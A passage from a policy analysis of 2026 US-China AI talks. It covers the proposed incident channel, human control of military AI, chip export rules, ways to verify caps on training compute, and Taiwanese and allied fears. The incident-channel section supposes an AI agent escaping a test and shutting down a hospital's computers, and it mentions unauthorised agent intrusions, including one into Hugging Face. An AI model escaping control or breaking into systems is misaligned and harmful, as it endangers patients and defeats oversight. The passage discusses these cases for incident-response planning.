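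The summit went further than Trump had suggested. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would begin by November. Guo used the term "artificial intelligence" instead. He also called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China thus presents the talks as part of a wider system of governance, which Trump does not want.

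Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech whose text the Treasury released, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This resembles what Sheehan and other supporters of modest talks had recommended. But *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that Bessent described a dialogue the two countries were still establishing. By 28 November there was no public sign that the first session had taken place.

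### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, reported in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times. The United States had not published an account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting, so the American version comes mainly from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

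Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his remarks leave the scope of the agreement unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A gun that automatically shoots down drones would fall under the first wording but probably not the second.

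*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Xi's reported words concern AI in general and don't mention the armed forces, so they are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it. Without that confirmation, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima statement.

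Some reports also said the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC. The wording may not be exact, because the article gives sums in yen and seems to translate his remarks back into English. Trump also says in the article that he and Xi did not discuss what "minimum" meant.

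Trump confirmed the general idea at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). So far, the guardrails are only an intention announced by one of the two presidents. Two months earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI alone. The technology failures of November, which led him to replace the White House cyber director, may have contributed to the change.

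### How an incident channel would work

Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test in Hangzhou and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Ohio. For a warning to reach Washington in time to help, several things would have to happen:

1. The company reports the incident to its own government. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need to require this of their major AI companies. Such rules exist only in part. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but to a state office. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, a category that would miss some AI failures.

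2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage. The governments have not published a threshold.

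3. A named office sends the warning. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions, which in the United States would probably mean CAISI. As of 17 November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

4. The other government receives the message and responds. It would need to know which systems the agent has reached, whether it is still active and how to stop it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. EconoTimes found no public explanation of what would follow an alert.

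5. Both sides protect the information they exchange. A useful warning might reveal how the agent got in, and the recipient could use the same weakness in an attack of its own. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides handle this problem. They have published no rules for it.

So far, the two governments have agreed to create a channel, and each country has some of the domestic reporting the channel would need. Even a working channel would not guarantee that the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

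Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models, which assumes that the developer's country finds out first. In July, however, Hugging Face knew of the intrusion before OpenAI did. The channel would be more useful if the victim's government could also ask whether a foreign model was responsible, though officials might hesitate because asking would reveal that an attack had succeeded.

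### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries' data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. US export law can attach conditions to a chip even after it leaves the country, so a data centre in Malaysia, for example, might have to turn away Chinese customers to keep its supply of American chips. Bessent said remote access "has been curtailed". HotNews.ro describes the rules as interim, so they could still change.

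The two countries still trade in chips. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence. According to Bessent, they have ordered few because China is trying to develop its own chips. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he noted that China would then make its own.

Bessent argued that the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. He has a point, since a government can try to outpace its rival and still want to avoid an accidental war. The argument is weaker for sharing methods for testing advanced models, because Chinese officials may suspect that Washington will use what it learns to decide which technology to restrict next. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said in a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times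 that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete.

Trump set another limit in his speech at the Pacific summit, saying the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, though he acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine. This is consistent with his promise of joint guardrails if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to rules made by two. Other governments would have reason to worry about such a policy, because it would close the forums where they have a vote and leave Washington and Beijing free to make their own arrangements.

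As published, though, the agreements between the two governments do much less to other countries than the American chip rule does:

| | US-China agreements on AI | The chip rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each government for itself, after talks | The United States alone |
| Who is bound? | The two governments, by political promises | Chip sellers, and data centres abroad that want American chips |
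| Who enforces? | Nobody | The United States |
| Did those bound consent? | Yes | Their governments had no vote; a data centre can refuse only by giving up the chips |

The agreements bind no third state and provide for no joint enforcement. They amount to dialogue and a promise on nuclear weapons that resembles a very light form of bilateral arms control. The United States made the chip rule alone and aimed it at China, so it is not joint governance either, even though it applies in third countries.

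### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who wants Washington to extend its lead before bargaining, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still sees some value in talks to help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

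Other specialists who spoke to VOA expect just as little at first but think a small start could lead to more. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the easiest place to begin is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

The record since 2023 favors McGuire's side of the argument so far. The two governments agreed to talk in 2023, met once, stopped, and agreed in 2026 to talk again. But the incident channel is new, and if Bessent's account is accurate, the principle of human control now covers other major military operations as well as nuclear weapons.

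Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use the meeting to name the offices that will run the channel and settle a threshold for warnings. But they also have to finish negotiating tariff cuts and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Those trade issues could easily leave little time for AI.

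People who see what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI as a first step can find some encouragement in the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test-ban treaty less than two months later. But the hotline did not lead to the treaty, and both followed the Cuban missile crisis. Nothing AI has done so far has frightened Washington and Beijing as much as that crisis frightened Washington and Moscow.

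## What a binding two-power agreement would need

An agreement between the United States and China to cap the size of AI training runs in both countries would be bilateral arms control, and it would go well beyond the talks, warnings and statements of principle the two governments have agreed on so far. The cap would last only if four conditions held. Both governments would have to prefer it to continuing to race. Each would need a way to detect cheating by the other without exposing too many of its own secrets. Each would have to make its own companies and officials comply. And together they would have to stop anyone else from taking the lead.

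### Preferring a deal to the race

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that governments have to be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce it. In September 2026 neither government looked very open to one. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit*. David Sacks said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

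A cap on training is unattractive to Washington because Chinese laboratories could catch up to it and erase the American lead. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty led by the two powers, admit that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty. Beijing has different reasons to refuse. Chinese models are only months behind, so Chinese leaders may expect to catch up without a deal. A cap would also leave the United States with far more chips than China for running existing models.

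Both governments can expect to gain from a race that only one can win. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that winning is worth 100 units, losing costs 100, and a deal is worth nothing to either side. If each government puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, each expects to gain 20 by racing and refuses the deal. Now suppose both also see a chance *q* that the race ends in a disaster costing each of them 500. Racing is then worth

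20(1 − *q*) − 500*q*

which is negative once *q* exceeds about 4 percent. A fairly small fear of disaster could therefore outweigh a good deal of confidence, but both governments would have to share it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could change minds quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

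Each side would also want something in return. Washington would probably ask for inspections, limits on open-weight models and an end to the distillation of American models. Beijing would ask above all for chips. The Business Times notes that a deal on distillation would require the two countries to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it.

The United States has so far refused to discuss chips in AI talks with China. It kept export controls out of its September proposal for an AI incident channel, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not even consider trading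 better chips for limits on China's open-weight models.

Verification might make such a trade safer. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use American chips could replace bans on selling to whole countries. China could then buy advanced chips for data centres that inspectors monitored. Washington would give up part of its advantage in computing power but learn much more about what Chinese laboratories were doing. Beijing would have to rely on chips that the United States could stop supplying at any time.

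### Inspections and secrets

Rivals could save a great deal of money by limiting their weapons together, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the difficulty is that inspectors checking for compliance may also learn things that would help their side in a war or an arms race. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a country can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

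In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, monitoring deters secret arming if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value the deal saves, *G* is what the new weapons would gain for the cheating state compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most the state stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Monitoring would have to be very good if a state could arm quickly and the weapons were decisive, and both might be true of advanced AI.

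Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Such inspections would leave neither side militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the expense of arming.

A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a country gains 10 units by breaking an AI limit undetected and loses 30 if the other side catches it. With a probability *p* of detection, cheating doesn't pay if

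10(1 − *p*) < 30*p*

so detection must exceed 25 percent. Suppose that inspections this strong would reveal secrets worth 6 to the inspected country, while the deal saves it only 5. It would be 1 unit worse off and would refuse. If engineers then found a method that caught cheating just as often but cost only 3 in lost secrets, the country would be 2 units better off, and a deal would be possible again. The size of the prize matters too. If undetected cheating gained 90 instead of 10, detection would have to exceed 75 percent.

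Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see such large ships during the years it took to build them. They reached no agreement on air forces, because factories for civilian aircraft could switch quickly to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked those factories, but British officials feared that inspections would reveal how low their military stocks had fallen. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman think it did so because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

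The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how a better verification method can save a deal. American negotiators at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them at their own sites. The United States later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. These cases fit the theory well, though governments also had other reasons to disagree in each.

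A large AI data centre is easy to see, but the work inside is hard to classify because the same chips can train a model the agreement forbids or serve ordinary customers. The chips also hold a company's most valuable software, and sometimes military work. China may worry about its political secrets too. In September Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A government with that fear would be slow to admit American inspectors.

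### What each method can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking compliance with a limit into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring the chips at declared sites, and finding hidden ones.

Tracking new chips is the most practical way to verify an agreement. A register could record each AI chip from the factory to the data centre, because only a handful of companies, most of them outside both countries, can make the chips and their essential parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

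A register would not find chips that people had already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because sites of this size need unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These limits come largely from one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government deliberately concealed it.

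Whether a hidden site of 10,000 H100s matters depends on the cap on training compute. At half their top speed, the chips would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second and would take 28 hours to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Two other proposals set the cap at 10²⁷, which would take the same chips more than three years. A high cap is therefore much easier to check than a low one, but it allows more powerful models. Better training methods also make every cap less effective over time.

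At declared sites, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were doing what their owner claimed. Researchers are working on several ways to do this:

- **Records kept by the chips.** Some AI chips, including the H100, have protected areas that even the owner can't tamper with, and these could keep a trustworthy record of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this does not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, as all frontier training is.
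- **Network taps.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every cable into and out of a data centre. It would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passed. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and have a secure facility check it without exposing its contents. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
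- **Repeating the work.** Inspectors could run a sample of the declared work again and compare the results. AI calculations usually vary slightly from one run to the next, which gives a cheat an excuse for a mismatch and even a place to hide messages. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to reproduce results exactly, which would remove the excuse.

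These methods reveal nothing about buildings that inspectors don't know exist. They are also of little use against small research projects. According to work cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small.

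To detect secret projects, governments would depend heavily on whistleblowers and auditors. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards modelled on an American programme for financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. An engineer who reported a secret state project in China would take a far greater risk than one who reported a company in California.

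| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where new AI chips go | Chips sold before the register began | Feasible with today's few manufacturers |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites; what the chips are doing | Usable now for large sites |
| Records kept by chips | What a chip has run | Work spread over many chips; flaws hidden by a supplier | Needs much more research |
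| Network taps, power sensors and repeated work | Whether declared work matches the evidence | Anything at undeclared sites | Still in development |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and auditors | Secret projects, even small ones | Projects with few and loyal staff | Mostly usable now, with uncertain results |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially any violation | Well-hidden projects | In use, though other countries can't easily check the findings |

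Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, each able to verify compliance by itself. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Combining weak methods would still improve the chance of detection. If three independent methods each had a 10 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. That would just pass the threshold in the earlier example, but it would fall well short if a decisive lead in AI were at stake.

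### Binding one's own side

A treaty on AI would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. An American president can make an executive agreement without that support, but the next president can abandon it. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI within days of taking office in 2025. That April, Camp and Bachman (2025) wrote in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it was unclear whether agencies would finish the work Biden had assigned them in a related memorandum, which included a strategy for international AI rules.

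Congress could also block the most likely bargain, in which a president offers chips in return for restraint, by forbidding the sale. A bipartisan bill would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe members who want tough new limits on sales to China. But political change can also help. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty around a new leader can make arms control possible.

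Private developers may be less of an obstacle to an agreement than they once seemed. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide, which he said would require cooperation with China. The Business Times reports that he vowed to slow Anthropic's work on its most advanced models. OpenAI and xAI have also asked for restraint, so a government can hardly claim that industry would never accept it.

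These appeals are weak evidence that the United States could keep a binding promise. A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again as soon as a competitor gets ahead. Trump described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and his later talk of joint guardrails did not include a slower pace. Amodei's essay did not win over Beijing either. He wanted to keep the restrictions on chips and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Korea Times. Amodei can consistently want both a slower race and an American lead, but his position asks China to slow down while it is behind.

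The Chinese Communist Party has firm control of companies, so the harder problem is that nobody can make the party itself comply with an agreement. If the leadership decided to break one, Chinese courts and newspapers would not expose the violation, so other countries would depend more on inspections.

Both governments would find it difficult to allow inspections of military data centres. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think Iran would have refused access to the bases because inspectors might have gathered information for an attack. An AI agreement could leave out military sites for the same reason, but a government that wanted to cheat could then put its chips there.

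### Keeping others from taking the lead

Even if both countries obeyed a cap, it could fail because of a third country. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These rough estimates suggest that a deal between only two countries would do little more than give them time before others caught up.

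The United States and China could gain more time by controlling chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. But the two countries could not control the supply without the cooperation of others, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make essential parts and machines. They would also have to deal with the open-weight models already in circulation.

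Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join a coalition led by the two powers, some attracted by security guarantees and access to computing facilities, and others pressured by sanctions. If France or India still trained a model larger than the cap allowed and the coalition punished it, Washington and Beijing would be enforcing their own rule on a country that had not consented to it, which goes beyond bilateral arms control. A two-power cap meant to last for decades would therefore tend to become a condominium, an arrangement in which two powers jointly govern others.

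### Would Beijing cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg claim in a July 2026 article that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. The other reason they give is that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, published the article. It compares the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear treaties. Like them, Sacks thinks verification is impossible for AI, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

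Another paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that catching a violation isn't enough either. It says U.S. officials are usually "loath to call out" cheating because they want to protect the arms control process, so they keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped.

The claims about Beijing's motives are hard to reconcile. If China wanted an agreement so that it could cheat, it should have welcomed proposals for a slowdown, yet Sacks says it rejected them. Perhaps Beijing likes broad declarations but dislikes limits that anyone could check. In that case, the problem is that China would refuse a serious agreement, and insisting on inspections would quickly show whether this is true.

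In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible if monitoring is good enough, even though each side will break its word whenever that pays. They also read the Versailles case differently. British and French officials believed that inspections of Germany worked while they lasted, and the British became worried as the Allies withdrew the inspectors in the 1920s. This supports the institute's point about political will more than the claim that governments can't detect cheating.

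The sceptics are right to doubt that verification would work for small projects, or for any limit low enough for a hidden site to break within days. Their case is weaker for a limit that only a very large data centre could exceed. Their own plan also depends on knowing where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced technology unilaterally, but they describe smugglers who allegedly misled American suppliers, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. A chip register would help Washington enforce either such a ban or a treaty.

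The argument about political will is harder to answer. An American president who learned of a Chinese violation just before a summit or a trade deal would have good reason to keep quiet, and a Chinese leader could face the same temptation. The two governments could make the response more automatic. For example, the United States could deliver chips to monitored Chinese data centres in instalments, each after a successful inspection. Stopping a delivery takes less courage than imposing sanctions, and both sides would know the penalty in advance. But the United States would have to sell China some of the advanced chips it now withholds.

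## Taiwan and US allies: the fear of being traded away

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that the United States might sell to China in return for restraint on AI. The Taiwanese government would not take part in negotiations over such a deal, because China claims the island as its own territory. Many people in Taiwan, and in allied countries such as Japan and South Korea, fear that President Trump will give up part of their security to get an agreement with Xi Jinping. So far they have worried much more about trade deals and arms sales than about AI.

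### Abandonment and entrapment

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) gives the standard account of such fears. A country with an ally risks abandonment, in which the ally fails to give promised support, and entrapment, in which the ally draws it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type*, a thesis that builds on Snyder's work, explains why one risk tends to rise as the other falls. When a country commits itself more firmly, its ally has less reason to leave, but the country will find it harder to stay out of the ally's wars. Loosening the commitment makes it easier for both to leave.

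A country's cooperation with an adversary affects its allies much as a looser commitment to them would. If Washington and Beijing signed an AI agreement that both valued, war between them would become less likely, so Japan, which hosts American bases, would be less likely to be drawn into one. But the United States would also have something to lose by siding with Japan or Taiwan against China, and its allies would have to wonder whether it would risk the agreement over a blockade or a disputed islet.

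Allies can sometimes prevent this kind of cooperation. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's growing closeness to France and Russia frightened Germany. Snyder writes that Grey could do little to reassure Germany because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. The Cold War superpowers were freer to conciliate each other because they depended much less on their allies than their allies did on them. The United States has similar freedom today, except that it relies on Taiwan for chips.

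Snyder used "abandonment" narrowly, to mean breaking a specific alliance obligation. The United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, but has had none with Taiwan since 1980. Taiwan can therefore be abandoned only in the wider sense, when a partner withholds support that Taiwan was counting on.

### What Taipei and Tokyo remember

On 15 July 1971 President Nixon announced on television that he would visit China. Henry Kissinger had arranged the trip in secret talks in Beijing the week before. Japan had long followed the United States in keeping its distance from Beijing, and its prime minister, Eisaku Sato, learned of the change only minutes before the broadcast. The Japanese call the announcement the Nixon shock. That October, while Kissinger was in Beijing again, the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the Communist government and expelled Taiwan's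 representatives.

In the secret talks, Kissinger told Zhou Enlai that about two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan were there because of the Vietnam War and would leave when it ended. This gave Beijing a reason to help end the war. In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States promised more vaguely to reduce the forces "as the tension in the area diminishes". It also acknowledged the view of Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, and said it did not challenge that view. These negotiations are the closest precedent for an AI bargain at Taiwan's expense, because Washington linked its military presence on the island to Chinese help with a separate problem.

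In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing from 1 January 1979 and end its recognition of Taipei. A few hours before the announcement, the American ambassador woke Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, in the middle of the night to tell him. The US defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later.

Congress, which Carter had barely consulted, passed the Taiwan Relations Act in April 1979. Under the act, the United States will provide Taiwan with defensive arms and keep the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but it isn't obliged to fight. In August 1982 President Reagan's government told Beijing that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. The month before, it had privately given Taipei six assurances, including that it had set no date for ending the sales and had not agreed to consult Beijing about them in advance. These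 were political promises that a later president could drop.

### Arms sales as leverage in 2026

Trump has cast doubt on the promise about consultation. *What Asia fears more than a US-China showdown* (Browne, 2026) reports that before his visit to Beijing in May, White House officials insisted that Taiwan policy was not on the table, yet Trump told reporters he would discuss arms sales with Xi. After the visit, he said he was holding back a $14 billion weapons package for Taiwan. AsiaOne's *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026) reports that he called it a "very good negotiating chip".

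Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American policy on Taiwan was unchanged, and the official wording has stayed the same. Xi wanted Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, but according to China's own account of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said only that the United States "does not support" it, which Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* identifies as Washington's long-standing formula. Zack Cooper, an Asia specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, thought it unlikely that the two presidents had reached any agreement on Taiwan in Shenzhen. But the weapons were still awaiting approval, and he told Fakti.bg's *Expert* that the decision might not come until after the G20 summit in December. Taiwan therefore has reason to be anxious even if Rubio is right, because Trump has kept the policy while withholding some of the support it promises.

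Taiwan's government has reacted calmly in public. Before the September summit its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, repeated Washington's assurance that nothing had changed, and in November its Mainland Affairs Council said that Taiwan would be a peripheral issue at most in Shenzhen. Opinion polls show more doubt:

| Pollster, 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|
| Academia Sinica, January | 34 percent consider the United States a credible country, down from 45 percent in 2021 |
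| Institute for National Defense and Security Research, late May | Asked how best to keep Taiwan safe, 44.9 percent chose self-reliant defence, 29.7 percent goodwill towards China and 11.8 percent closer defence ties with the United States |
| United Daily News, September | 47 percent think the United States would send troops, and 47 percent doubt that it will keep selling arms |

Trump's remark about a negotiating chip cannot explain all of this, because Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, carried out its survey four months before he made it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help* (2026). The same survey found that 69.5 percent of respondents favoured buying American weapons, so the figure for defence ties in May was probably low because people could choose only one answer. On the May question, 65 percent of supporters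 of the opposition Kuomintang chose goodwill towards China, compared with 4 percent of supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, according to Aytekin's *Tayvanlılar, Çin'e iyi niyet göstermeyi ABD ile işbirliğinden daha güvenli görüyor* (2026).

Nearly 80 percent of Taiwanese respondents said China had not reduced its military pressure after the May summit, according to *Public sees no easing in pressure from China* (Su, 2026). In September, a larger share of respondents than the previous year expected American troops to help, but *2026兩岸關係大調查／川習會前的台灣民意* (聯合新聞網, 2026), a commentary on the United Daily News website, still found it alarming that the share was below half.

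Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, angered Beijing in 2025 by saying that a conflict over Taiwan could draw in Japan. Browne cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump asked her to tone down her language, and writes that China later sanctioned 40 Japanese companies and restricted tourism. William Chou of the Hudson Institute told the website War on the Rocks that Japanese officials felt "cautious relief" after the May summit, partly because of Rubio's firm words and a call between Takaichi and Trump. By September, two senior lawmakers in Takaichi's party were telling Reuters that their greatest fear was that the United States would soften its position on Taiwan in exchange for Chinese purchases of American goods.

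The United States had also moved missile defence batteries out of South Korea for the war with Iran, along with an aircraft carrier group from the South China Sea, where the Philippines has maritime disputes with China. Browne adds that Trump's trade talks with Beijing did not address the Chinese practices that threaten Philippine industry. After the September summit, Roy (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips* that both allies had hoped for more American support and were left envying the welcome Xi received.

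### A general G2 or an AI deal

Most of these complaints concern a general G2, the pairing of the United States and China that Trump has invoked since 2025, and hardly any mention AI. Browne describes a fear that a "superpower condominium" will run the world while smaller countries fall into line. A Japanese economic official quoted by War on the Rocks worried that the new American and Chinese trade and investment boards would make a G2 seem normal and leave China free to coerce others economically. These critics fear the relationship as a whole, so they would have reason to worry even if the two governments never discussed AI again.

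Taiwanese comment on AI talks has been milder. Tang Shao-cheng, writing in the United Daily News, thinks the two powers have good reason to discuss incident reporting and misuse, and that Taiwan could help by being a dependable link in the supply chain (Watching America's *US-China AI Co-opetition and Taiwan's Role* (2026) carries an English translation). Lee Yen-hsiu, a Kuomintang legislator, expects AI arms control to be harder than nuclear arms control. She compares advanced chips to nuclear fuel in 聯合新聞網's *川普宣布簽署AI憲法* and concludes that Taiwan will be decisive in the contest. Neither writer describes the AI talks as a betrayal. But Lee's party and the newspaper both favour closer ties with China, so these two writers are a poor guide to what the governing party and its voters think.

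### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and OpenAI has turned to Taiwan's TSMC to make its first in-house chip. A war or a blockade would cut American AI labs off from most of their new hardware.

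This dependence gives Washington a strong reason to protect Taiwan, but also to move the factories, since few governments would want a vital industry to depend on an island 130 kilometres from a rival's coast. Taiwan has tried to use the dependence without provoking resentment. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that at a trade show in early September, Taiwan presented itself as a democratic and reliable supplier and signalled that it would share the industry's benefits with its partners.

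Chips probably matter less to Beijing's plans for Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, points out that Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before they cared about AI. Chinese regulators are also considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's, which would make little sense if China planned to seize those factories. But if China stopped using TSMC, it would lose less by attacking Taiwan, and it might see an advantage in depriving American AI labs of chips.

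### Three ways an AI bargain could cost Taiwan

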